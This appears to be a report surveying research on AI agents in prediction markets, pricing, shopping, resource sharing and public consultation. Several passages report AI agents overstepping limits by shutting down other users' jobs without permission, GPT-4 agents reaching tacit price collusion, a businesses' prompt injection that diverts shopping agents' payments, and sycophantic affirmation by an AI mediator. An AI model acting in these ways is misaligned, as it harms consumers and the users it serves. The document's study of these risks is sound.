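In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) tested whether AI agents can interpret a price at all, using 1,772 small markets. In each market, three AI traders held private clues that together settled a yes-or-no question. The questions had four levels of difficulty. At the easiest level, a trader had to work out only one other trader's clue. The hardest was a version of the "dirty faces" puzzle, in which people can see every forehead but their own and must work out whether theirs is dirty from what the others do or don't do. This requires reasoning about what others think that others know.

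In theory, fully rational traders would reach the right price at every level of difficulty. The median market priced the correct answer at almost $1 at the two easier levels, 73 cents at the third and 50 cents at the hardest, where the price contained no information. People have shown a similar limit in comparable experiments. Galanis cites an analysis of 664 experimental markets with human traders, in which prices reflected nearly all the public information but less than half of what traders knew privately.

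Letting the agents post messages, extending trading or telling them to plan ahead made no difference to accuracy. The agents shared much less in their messages than they wrote in their private notes. Using more capable agents mostly reduced the number of markets whose final prices put near certainty on the wrong answer, and did not improve the typical market. Galanis repeated the experiment in April 2026 with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better than the earlier ones at the three easier levels. At the hardest level they failed about as often, but their prices tended to stay near 50 cents, which is much safer for someone relying on the price than the confidently wrong prices the earlier models often produced. Newer models have since replaced these too, and may do better.

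### Bots in real markets

The best recent evidence that a market can be accurate with unrepresentative traders comes from markets in which people trade. Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, analysed trading on the American exchange Kalshi before the 2024 presidential election. Its election traders were 86 percent male, and half were under 30. Kalshi and three other markets without tight betting limits had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185 in the national race (lower is better), compared with 0.241 to 0.252 for the leading poll-based models. PredictIt, which allowed each trader to invest only $850 per contract, scored 0.219.

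Crane and Strumpf attribute this to incentives. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93 percent of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to how their neighbourhoods voted. Occasional traders did bet along political lines, but they traded too little money to set the price. Incentives also require enough money in the market. In 24 contests for the House of Representatives that drew less than $250,000 in total, a polling model beat Kalshi, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241 (lower is better).

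The evidence is weaker than the number of races suggests. The markets gave Donald Trump better odds than the polling models did, and he won the presidency and all seven battleground states, so those results amount to little more than one event. If the explanation is right, however, it matters whether the most active AI traders have independent information and lose money when they are wrong, and it matters little whether AI traders resemble the public.

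Bots already do much of the trading in some markets. Polymarket is the largest prediction market with a public record of every account. Dune, a data firm, found that among traders who accepted standing offers there in the 30 days to 15 March, automated accounts made 55 to 62 percent of the volume in markets lasting 5 or 15 minutes and 45 percent in hourly ones. PYMNTS's *Most Polymarket Users Lose Money as Top Accounts Win Big* reports that 5 percent of accounts made 75 percent of the volume on the whole site. All such shares are rough. Researchers at Columbia University estimated that about a quarter of the trading over three years was artificial, with users rapidly buying and selling the same contracts, according to Bloomberg's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025). The market is also changing quickly. Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between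 May and July, and sports accounted for most of that growth, according to Radde's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026).

*Most prediction market traders are losing money while bots rack up gains*, a Bloomberg analysis by Silverman, Popper and Patino, counted an account as a bot if it averaged at least 50 trades per active day or made 1,000 in total. This definition includes simple scripts and excludes a language model that trades twice a week, so none of the figures measures the share of trading done by AI. The bot accounts together made $131 million between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and all other accounts together lost the same amount. Most bots also lost money, and 823 accounts made most of the profit.

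Silverman and colleagues cite Joshua Della Vedova, who devised the definition. He found that ordinary traders picked the right outcome more often than the winning bots did, but bought late and at bad prices. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* explains that late buyers are usually right because the price already reflects the news. Someone who pays 95 cents gains 5 when right and loses 95 when wrong. Bots that arrive early may make the price move faster, and those that keep offers open make it easier for others to trade, but their profits are not evidence that they contribute information.

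In ordinary financial markets, firms have used trading algorithms for decades. Galanis cites studies in which these algorithms made trading cheaper and helped prices reflect news faster, and one in which they discouraged traders from gathering information, because algorithms can detect and exploit an informed trader's orders. More autonomous agents are newer. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to their accounts. Professional trading desks are more cautious. The Full FX's *AI in Markets* reports the standards body FMSB's view that AI in wholesale markets works inside systems that people supervise and doesn't yet trade autonomously.

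Regulators worry most about volatility. *AI in Capital Markets*, a factsheet from the Dutch markets regulator AFM, warns that similar models, or different models that read the same news, could push prices away from underlying values and turn small shocks into large ones. The factsheet doesn't estimate how much trading AI does. Breeden (2026) discussed the same danger in *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England, and The Next Web (2026) quotes her warning that agents with similar training could "amplify volatility in stress". The evidence so far comes from simulations and from past crashes that involved much simpler algorithms.

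### Who decides what happened

A prediction market pays out only after someone decides what happened. Traders anticipate that decision, so an unreliable process for making it distorts the price from the start.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes two existing methods for deciding the outcomes of prediction markets. Kalshi employs a team that checks the sources named in each contract and has a committee for ambiguous cases. Polymarket uses a system called UMA, in which anyone can propose an answer by putting down a deposit. The answer stands if nobody objects within a set period of two hours to two days. About 1.5 percent of proposals are disputed and go to a vote among holders of UMA's digital tokens. Voters on the losing side forfeit some of their tokens.

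AI could settle prediction-market questions faster and more cheaply. Kota gave 1,189 settled Kalshi questions to three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama-3.3-70B. The best model was right 82.4 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4 percent of the time. A simple majority of three judges as accurate as the best model would have been right about 92 percent of the time if their errors had been independent. The models' actual errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69. All three models worked from the same search results, so a misleading article could mislead them all.

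Letting Kota's models debate lowered their accuracy to about 76 percent, because a confident but wrong model sometimes persuaded the others to abandon correct answers. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, however, panels of different models improved by discussing a debate. One likely reason is that those panels started at 58 percent, so they had fewer correct answers to lose.

Kota therefore recommends settling a question automatically only when all the models agree with high confidence, and sending the rest to people. This rule covered 47 percent of the questions and was right in 97.9 percent of those cases, which leaves about a dozen wrong payouts. These errors are the hardest to notice because disagreement between the models is what sends a question to a person. The models were small or old, and current ones would surely make fewer mistakes, but the rule would still miss any errors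 they share.

The danger is greater if the traders use the same models as the settlement system. The same misreading of the contract would then affect the price and decide the payout, making the market look very accurate. Even a trader who noticed the mistake would earn most by betting that the settlement system would make it. If any trader can pay to start a human appeal, as with UMA, someone on the losing side at least has a reason to check the decision.

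### High prices without an agreement

Sellers' software can distort prices without making any factual error. Suppose two petrol stations each earn 10 a day when both charge a high price and 5 when both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns 15 and the other earns 2, so cutting is more profitable on any single day. But if the rival responds with low prices for the next two days, and each day's profit counts for 95 percent as much as the previous day's, cutting brings in 24.3 over the three days, while keeping the price high brings in 28.5. If both owners expect such a response, both keep their prices high.

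An agreement between sellers to collude is illegal in most countries. Tacit collusion produces the same outcome without an agreement, and competition law covers it much less. Economists used to think it was hard to sustain, because each seller has to guess how the others will respond.

In 2020 the economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello showed that simple learning programs can arrive at it by trial and error. Their programs used Q-learning. Each keeps a table with an entry for every combination of the last round's prices and a price it could charge now. The entry estimates all the profit that will follow from that choice. After each round, the program updates the entry it used:

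new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit this round + *δ* × best estimate for the next round)

*α* sets how fast the program learns, and *δ* sets how much weight it gives to later profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes tries one at random. Since the table includes the rival's last price, the program can learn to respond to a cut. Whenever it tries a lower price and the rival responds with low prices, its estimate for cutting falls. Nobody writes a rule about retaliation, and the programs exchange no messages.

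After hundreds of thousands of simulated rounds, two such programs typically earned 70 to 90 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make over competing firms. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price once. The other cut its price too, and over the next few rounds both returned to their earlier prices. This response matters because high prices alone might just mean that the programs had failed to learn to compete. With three or four sellers, the extra profit shrank but did not disappear.

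No firm would wait hundreds of thousands of rounds, and real markets are messier than the simulation. The best-known field evidence is a study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The researchers couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station altered its price and how fast it reacted to rivals. Where two stations competed, profit margins did not change if only one appeared to adopt the software, but rose by 28 percent in the 2020 version of the study if both did. The rise began only about a year after adoption. This delay fits programs that gradually learn not to undercut each other, but it doesn't prove that they did, since rivals that buy from the same supplier might also receive similar recommendations.

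Language models don't need such a training period. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer reported in 2024 that agents built on GPT-4 reached prices above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds of a similar simulation. Each agent saw past prices and sales, kept written notes for itself, and had instructions to maximise long-run profit, which didn't mention cooperating with the rival. Small changes in the wording of the instructions had large effects on prices. Agents reminded that lower prices sell more goods charged less, though still more than competing firms would. Some agents' notes mentioned avoiding a price war. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the experiment doesn't show what current agents would charge, but it suggests that a seller could end up colluding after giving its agent an ordinary instruction.

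Collusion among traders would also make prices less informative. Galanis cites simulations by Dou and colleagues in which AI speculators with private information learned to share profits by trading less aggressively on what they knew. Where prices contained little random noise, each program learned to punish a rival that traded too much, as in Calvano's simulations. Where there was more noise, unlucky losses led the programs to stop trading aggressively, and they all did so because they learned in the same way. This second kind of collusion involves no strategy, so an investigator who looked only for retaliation would miss it. Galanis also cites experiments in which algorithmic market makers had difficulty learning competitive prices.

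### Shopping through an agent

Buyers who also use agents could in principle compare every seller and undo some of this. In 2025, Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated town called Magentic Marketplace to test how well such agents do. Agents for 100 customers dealt with agents for 300 businesses. Each customer's agent received a request, such as a meal with certain dishes at a restaurant with certain amenities, then searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, and paid for the offer it chose. The researchers had generated all the needs and prices, so they could calculate how close each result came to the best possible one.

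The strongest models came close when the search tool returned the most suitable businesses. They did much worse with realistic searches and more options. All the models also favoured whichever offer arrived first, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. A dishonest business could get some of the weaker models to send it payments by hiding instructions in its messages.

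Newer models may be better shoppers. But if they still prefer early offers, businesses will invest in quick replies at the expense of quality, and winning prices will be a poor guide to which offers were good. A marketplace could remove the advantage of replying early, without changing the models, by holding all offers until a deadline and then showing them together in random order.

### One agent for everyone or one each

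Buyers' agents can also interfere with one another when they need the same limited resource. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a "coordinator", a single agent that served all users, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They used five models and 77 scenarios, most of which they ran 20 times. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order, with teams whose agents could send messages.

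| Shared resource | What counts as success | Coordinator | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget for 4 to 16 researchers | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of added code, as a share of the best possible | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Calendar of a fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84%, 74% | 71%, 65% |

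In a fourth setting, groups shared a food order or a holiday booking, and one person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The teams failed for different reasons in each setting. In the computing budget setting, many agents never acted. In teams of four, 66 percent of Sonnet 5 agents acted, but in teams of sixteen only 10 percent did. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, shut down or shrank other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it.

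In the group orders, the special request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in view when ordering only 47 to 67 percent of the time. When the researchers reran failed cases and blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 percent of them, compared with 46 percent in reruns without the block. Putting one agent in charge of placing the order hardly helped.

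In the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages (81 percent) than with them (70 percent). A clear procedure helped most. When every agent had instructions to book urgent patients the same day, act on information from relatives, and finish the booking before ending the call, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 71 to 95 percent, above the coordinator's 84 percent. The researchers tried these instructions only on teams, so a coordinator might also have benefited from them.

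Separate agents therefore need not do worse than a single agent, but someone has to supply their rules, while a single agent that sees everyone's requests can set priorities itself. Such an agent isn't always available, because people may not want to share their plans with it or may not trust it to weigh their interests fairly. The experiments also left out prices, the usual way to allocate scarce resources among strangers. The agents competed for free computing time, so an agent with a trivial job gave up nothing by taking it.

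### Auctions for agents

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose giving agents prices of their own. They classify agent economies by origin and permeability. Origin is whether people design the economy or it emerges as more agents begin to trade. Permeability is how much the agent economy and the human economy affect each other. In an unplanned, fully permeable economy, agents take part in ordinary markets, and Tomašev and colleagues think we are heading toward this. Robinhood's announcement is a step in that direction.

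Their main worry about permeability is spillover. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading contributed to a sudden collapse of American share prices, faster than people could respond. Agents that negotiate thousands of deals a second might cause a similar collapse in markets for computing power or transport. A separate currency for agents would give some protection, provided that rules limited how much of it anyone could exchange for ordinary money. Sealing the agents' economy off completely would prevent spillover, but it would also make that economy useless, because the agents couldn't buy anything people want.

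Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea for sharing resources from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user receives the same amount of the agents' currency, and the agents bid on their behalf. The result is fair if it passes the "envy test", meaning that no user would rather have someone else's purchases and leftover money than their own. Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits and two holiday flats are available. Ana's agent pays 70 for the one by the beach, and Ben's pays 40 for the one near the station. The result passes the test if Ana prefers the beach flat and 30 credits to the station flat and 60 credits, and Ben prefers the reverse. Ben can spend his remaining 60 credits on something that matters more to him.

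An auction like this for the shared computing budget would give each agent a reason to hold back on unimportant jobs. But it wouldn't necessarily finish the most valuable work, because with equal credits a user who has ten urgent jobs can bid no more in total than a user with one. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of fairness can reduce the overall benefit. They also note that a more capable agent may bid more cleverly with the same credits, and that people without agents have no say in the auction. They haven't tested their proposal in an experiment, and it would fail if an agent misjudged how much its user wants something, even if every bid were honest.

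### What to do with a copy

Auctions and equal budgets both assume that it is clear who the participants are. This is rarely in doubt for people. A plumber's skill, the duty to do the job, the liability for a leak and the right to be paid all belong to one person, who can't be duplicated. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, point out that software can separate all of these. An operator can copy an agent's skill without copying its account or its debts, and can create an agent that exists for a single task. They therefore argue that auctions, firms and contracts are only some of the possible economic institutions, the ones that suit human beings.

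To make this concrete, they simulated a market with sixteen agents that plan routes, an exact copy of each, and eight customers with 64 tasks. They ran it under three sets of rules:

- **The copy is a new supplier.** It owns its skill, takes on tasks and keeps the payment. The market ends with 40 participants.
- **The copy is licensed capacity.** The original agent owns the skill and receives the payment, while a temporary worker with no account does each task and then disappears. The market has 24 participants and goes through 64 temporary workers.
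- **The copy is a successor.** It inherits the original's standing commitment to do certain work but not its money. Original and copy share each duty, and whichever does the task is paid and releases the other. The market again has 40 participants.

All three markets completed the same tasks by the same routes in the same time, and differed only in who existed, who owed what and who received the money. Gurney and Morstatter found no close human equivalent of the third arrangement as a whole, though parts of it resemble inheritance and the division of a company.

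The simulation shows that such rules are consistent enough to run. Every task succeeded, so it did not test who would compensate a customer if an agent and its copy both failed to deliver. It also provides no evidence about efficiency or how agents would exploit the rules, and Gurney and Morstatter acknowledge that a wider search might keep producing familiar institutions. The choice of rules could still affect competition. Under the first set, a regulator who counts suppliers would see sixteen new competitors, but if the copies also set their prices with the same model, customers might be no better off.

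## Government decisions and public deliberation with AI participants

A government that wants to close a road or change who qualifies for a benefit is supposed to find out what people know and want, and to give reasons for what it does. Unlike a market, which leaves many choices to whoever will pay for them, it is supposed to include people with no money. The information passes through several stages before the government decides, and AI agents can now work at all of them.

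| Stage | What an agent can do | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | Explain the rules, then draft and send a comment or claim | The effort that showed somebody cared, and the certainty that a person sent it |
| Summary | Sort thousands of comments into themes | The one comment with a fact that nobody else knew |
| Deliberation | Suggest wording that a group can accept, or speak for an absent member | Open disagreement, and the chance to change one's mind by talking |
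| Decision | Recommend an outcome or choose it | An official who can explain the actual reasons |
| Implementation | Process claims and payments | Discretion in unusual cases |
| Appeal | Draft an appeal, or judge it | A fresh look, if the same model made the original decision |

An agent can act as a summariser, which condenses what people sent in; a mediator, which proposes a position for them to accept or reject; a representative, which speaks or votes for a particular citizen; or an official decision-maker, which settles a case. An agent's formal power is a poor guide to its influence. For example, a summariser has no formal power over a decision, but it can strongly affect the outcome if the minister reads only its summary of 20,000 comments.

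### Cheaper letters to the government

Many people with a good case used to give up on writing to a public body because it took too much time. When writing takes less effort, more of them do it. Boston saw a 33 percent increase in reports after it introduced an app for requesting city services, according to research cited by Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*. They use "agentic flooding" to mean a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that strains the service.

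A scan of public services in 12 countries found 2,288 candidate cases, of which 84, from 11 countries, met three criteria: AI could plausibly have made requests easier, demand had changed accordingly, and an official or reputable outside source blamed AI. Some German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits, largely attributed a 55 percent rise in cases in 2025 to AI-written claims. Australia's government considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests.

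These cases don't establish how much of any surge AI caused, as Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge. Officials may find AI a convenient explanation for a backlog, and the surge began around the release of ChatGPT in only some of the 12 services whose volumes the researchers chart. The term "agentic" is also stronger than the evidence supports, since in nearly every case people had a chatbot write the text and then handled the website and forms themselves. Similar complaints come from outside government. A correspondence officer at Britain's Labour Party said that half the emails the party receives involve AI in some way, according to a Guardian report relayed by Kommersant (2026).

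Valid claims are legitimate even when they flood a government office. Some governments knowingly keep procedures burdensome to limit how many people claim what the law already promises them. Schmitz and colleagues expect governments to be able to stop most floods, but the quickest methods are fees, limits on the number of requests and requirements to appear in person. Fees deter poor claimants more than rich ones, and limiting the number of requests doesn't stop a two-page complaint from growing to forty pages. Hiring staff or simplifying the form would keep the service open to everyone, but would take longer.

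### Ninety thousand objections to a vape ban

In October 2023 the UK government asked the public about its plans for a "smokefree generation" and for restrictions on disposable vapes. It received 118,756 responses, and the health department flagged 90,835 of them as the work of bots. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) summarises Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore's research on the episode. Nearly all the flagged responses opposed the restrictions, while four out of five valid respondents supported them. If every valid respondent answered that question, counting the flagged responses would have cut support from 80 percent to about 19 percent.

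The department left the flagged responses out and went ahead with the ban. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) adds that the flagged responses contained only multiple-choice answers, and that all but two answered just three questions. A short script could have produced them, and there is no evidence that a language model was involved, although The Guardian called the senders AI bots. Maani and Gilmore could not check the department's flagging or identify who sent the responses.

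Fabricated comments are older than language models. Vigier (2026) recounts in *The CRTC needs a plan for fake public opinion* that during the American dispute over net neutrality in 2017, somebody filed a comment in the name of a New York man who had been dead for seven years. New York's attorney general later concluded that nearly 18 million of the roughly 22 million comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced millions of them, and a college student on the other side produced millions more.

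Investigators caught these campaigns partly because the responses were so alike. A language model can easily remove that clue by giving each invented resident a job, a street and a slightly different grievance. Filters that detect repetition would then miss the worst campaigns but still flag honest people who had copied a charity's template.

The damage this does depends on what the responses are for. Consultations are best used to find facts and objections that officials had missed, and for that purpose 90,000 copies of an objection are worth no more than one. Because respondents are never a representative sample, the number of responses doesn't show how many people support a ban. An official who wants to know that can ask a random sample, which nobody can join by sending more forms. Checking that each respondent is a real person would also help, though such checks have drawbacks.

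### What a summary leaves out

Suppose a council receives 1,000 comments on a plan to close a road. About 600 mention traffic and 300 mention noise. One person writes that the diversion has no dropped kerb, so a neighbour in a wheelchair couldn't use it. An AI summary that ranks themes by frequency will put traffic and noise first and may leave out the kerb, the only problem the council didn't know about and could easily fix. Human summarisers leave such things out too, but there are usually several of them, and they don't all leave out the same things.

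In May 2025 the UK government reported the first use of its summariser, Consult, on a live consultation. More than 2,000 people had answered the Scottish government's questions about regulating cosmetic procedures. Consult identified themes and sorted the answers into them, while officials checked the themes and remained responsible for the policy. The government said the results nearly matched those of officials who did the same work by hand. Agreement on the main themes suggests that the tool captures common concerns, but it is little evidence that the tool catches points raised by only a few people.

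Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes letting participants trace and challenge an LLM-written summary of their contributions. Software would link each clause to the contributions behind it, partly by text similarity and partly by "knockout", in which the model rewrites the clause without a given contribution to see whether it changes. Participants could challenge up to three clauses per round, or more if few others shared their view. The design is a blueprint, without results from a real deliberation. If ten people made the same point, removing any one of their contributions would change nothing, so knockout would credit none of them with influence.

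### The Habermas Machine

A mediator does more than summarise, since it looks for a position that the members of a group will endorse. The best-known experiment is now history as far as the technology goes, because it used versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, named their system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who held that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. It works like this:

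1. About five people each write a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts many possible group statements. Another predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses the predictions to run a simulated election and pick drafts to show the group.
3. The members rank those drafts, and each writes a criticism of the winner.
4. The system revises the statement in light of the criticisms. The members rank the new versions, then choose between the best revised statement and the original winner.

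The voting rule prevents near-identical statements from splitting the vote, but it doesn't protect the group against copied voters.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. One compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups of six. A random member of each group became the mediator, received training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The other members preferred the system's statement 56 percent of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, even after the researchers controlled for its greater length. Outside raters found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no clear difference in how fairly they summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The mediators were not professionals, so the result doesn't show that the system would outperform a professional mediator.

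Tessler and colleagues also measured whether groups became less divided. Their index subtracts the share of members on one side from the share on the other, so a group split four to one scores 60 points and a unanimous group scores 100. The average score rose by about eight points. In the first of three sets of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23 to 39 percent. Groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions showed no change. However, when a group preferred a human mediator's statement to the machine's, it seemed to converge in much the same way. The convergence may therefore come from the procedure, in which a mediator hears everyone privately and then offers a text, rather than from the AI.

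The system gave weight to minority opinions as well as to the majority's. The researchers used a text-analysis model to place every opinion and statement on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". Minorities made up 29 percent of the divided groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions the same weight. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36 percent. People's own opinions still shifted towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

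In 2023, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population met online for three one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. On five of them, opinion moved in a consistent direction across groups. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, while opinion on Brexit did not change. The sessions had no expert witnesses, which citizens' assemblies normally have.

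### Whether agreement is the right goal

Critics, several of whom Zaghouani summarises, have objected less to the results than to what the system is built to maximise. Volpe argues that Habermas never meant deliberation to be steered towards consensus, and that optimising for consensus conflicts with people's freedom to reason in their own way. Palomo Hernández points out that choosing what to optimise is itself a political decision. Oleart and Palomo Hernández say that such tools turn politics into a technical problem. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, an early response to the experiment, held that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

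Tessler and colleagues answer part of this. A group statement can record a disagreement, and someone may endorse it as a fair account without sharing its view. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by members of the same team, suggests that a mediator could also clarify what a group disagrees about, which would set the agenda for its next discussion. That would be a different use of the system, and the 2024 results on endorsement provide little evidence of how well it would work.

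*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine does not inform its participants. It also doesn't check facts, so five people who share a false belief could endorse a well-written statement of it.

Later experiments on related kinds of mediation have had mixed results, though none repeats the 2024 design. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026), 47 percent of disputes with an AI mediator ended without a deal, compared with 58 percent with a human mediator and 54 percent with none. The two mediated groups had 55 and 50 disputes, so chance could easily produce the gap between them. The evidence that the AI calmed people down was better, since its messages reduced negative emotion and the human mediators' did not.

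The other experiment, in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), tested an AI mediator that prepares people for a negotiation by talking to each side beforehand. The AI affirmed what people said in 37 percent of its messages, about twice as often as human mediators. Afterwards, people who had talked to the AI rated the issues as slightly more important to them than before, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important. An AI that keeps agreeing with both sides may make them less willing to compromise. The researchers rewrote the mediator's instructions to make it challenge people more.

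### A London council tries it

Between September 2025 and March 2026, the London borough of Camden used several AI tools to ask residents about social care, in a trial led by the think tank Demos. Camden Council's *Who Cares?* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

More than 1,200 Camden residents answered an open question online about what would matter most if they or someone they loved needed care. The survey platform asked each person to agree or disagree with a few of the other answers, and an algorithm predicted how they would have voted on the rest. Camden didn't use these predictions because it had technical questions about them that the provider did not resolve.

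A panel of 41 residents, chosen at random to reflect the borough, then met online. Their discussion platform was supposed to run small groups without human facilitators. In Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, an organiser describes some groups sitting in silence at first and then improving, though quieter members still said little. To get through 71 proposals, the platform cut discussions to ten minutes, and many participants never saw some of the proposals they were ranking. Staff had to check the platform's AI analysis by hand. Almost nobody used the chatbot that answered questions using a library of trusted documents. For the final sessions, Camden went back to ordinary video calls.

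Camden Council's *We Care* (2026) ranks ten priorities, with choice and control over one's own care at the top, and sets out expectations for the council, the government and others. Between 83 and 97 percent of the 30 residents who stayed to the end of the exercise supported each group of expectations. Fifty-nine percent of the residents in the first round had never taken part in a council decision before. Camden had advertised on bus shelters, handed out leaflets and offered a £1,000 prize draw. These efforts probably explain the turnout better than the software does.

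### Agents that speak for absent people

Camden's unused predictions were a small case of software voting on someone's behalf. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Habermolt*, opening a public website where a persistent agent interviews its user, keeps a written memory of their views and joins debates while the user is away. The agent writes an opinion, can propose a group statement, and ranks everyone's proposals. The site picks a winner with the Schulze method, which favours a statement that beats each of the others head to head. Users can edit anything their agent has written, and the site then recalculates the result.

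By the time of the study, 159 agents had taken part in 140 debates. To test whether the agents' opinions reflected their users, Low and colleagues measured how similar opinions in the same debate were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Similarity averaged 0.745 when agents wrote from memory and 0.649 when they wrote after interviewing the user on the specific topic, so the interviews made the opinions more distinct. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase, "Technical safety governance is".

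Longer memories did not make the agents' opinions less alike. Agents that people brought from outside the site, which presumably ran on a wider range of models, had opinions that were just as alike (0.747). Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and users who complete one may already have stronger views, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The most likely explanation is still that the models said what they would say about a topic regardless of the user.

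Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents ran on the site ever revised an opinion, although a weekly email pointed each user to the agent action most likely to misrepresent them. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied or may never have looked. Correcting an agent's memory changed only its future contributions, so users would have to find and fix old mistakes one by one, with more to fix if the agent had joined more debates.

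Low and colleagues also report a trade-off in which statements that felt representative tended to be vague, while those that named an actor or a deadline lost support. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because AI judges, not users, did the scoring. In clear-cut comparisons, one judge found that a statement written to be specific suited the agents better than a plain summary 26 percent of the time, while the other judge found this 87 percent of the time.

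### Why predicting a vote is not the same as having it

Agents might represent people better if developers trained them on those people's past choices. Jairo Gudiño, Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo tried this in 2024 under the name "augmented democracy". They trained language models on the choices of Brazilians who had compared policies from the two main candidates' programmes in the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted further choices better than assuming that everyone backs their own side's policies. In an early version of their paper, the researchers reported accuracy of 69 to 76 percent, with higher accuracy for liberal and university-educated participants.

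Such differences can matter more than the average. In an invented example, a new housing scheme has the support of 45 percent of a town's 700 homeowners and 70 percent of its 300 tenants.

| How the town decides | Homeowners in favour | Tenants in favour | Total of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes | 315 | 210 | 525 |
| Agents are right about 82.5% of both groups | 327 | 189 | 516 |
| Agents are right about 90% of homeowners and 65% of tenants | 322 | 168 | 490 |

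In both of the last two rows, the agents guess correctly for 82.5 percent of the town. The scheme passes in one row and fails in the other because, when the agents guess wrong about tenants, they mostly mistake supporters for opponents.

Daniel Jarrett and colleagues proposed a different standard in 2025. As Low and colleagues describe it, an agent represents someone faithfully if the group reaches the same outcome with the agent as it would have with that person. This makes sense for a group of five, but in a town of 1,000, one vote rarely changes the outcome, so nearly any agent would pass unless the test replaced many people at once.

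Even a perfect prediction of a person's vote would not replace the vote, which is both evidence of what they want and an act by which they take part in a decision and accept some responsibility for it. Similarly, a bank that correctly predicts that a customer would sign a loan agreement can't hold her to a loan she never signed, because the choice was hers. One of the main purposes of deliberation is also to let people change their views, and a person whose agent debates in their absence learns nothing from the debate unless they read the result.

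People already delegate decisions. Shareholders appoint proxies, and voters elect representatives who decide thousands of questions that the voters never hear about. Someone who misses every council meeting because of night shifts may reasonably prefer an imperfect agent to no voice at all. This is a good argument for agents that a person has chosen, limited to certain topics and can dismiss, but it doesn't justify a government in simulating its citizens and treating the result as their decision. Habermolt falls between these cases because its users signed up but need not know about most of the debates their agents join. Predicted opinions could still be useful as a kind of poll if officials treat them as estimates and check them against real answers.

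### Inside the office and the legislature

There are few documented cases of an AI agent formally making a public decision. More often, software recommends a decision and an official approves it, and it is then hard to tell how much the official really decides.

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law about stolen water meters. The councillor who had proposed it then revealed that ChatGPT had written the text. The council's authority was intact because people cast every vote, but the other members might have read the text more closely if they had known that ChatGPT wrote it.

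In 2025, a cost-cutting team at the US Department of Veterans Affairs used a language model to recommend contracts to cancel. ProPublica obtained the code and reported that it gave the model only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth only thousands. The department said that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them. Such a review can save a contract that the model wrongly flagged, but reviewers can recover the information the model wasn't given only by reading the whole contract, which is the work the tool was meant to spare them.

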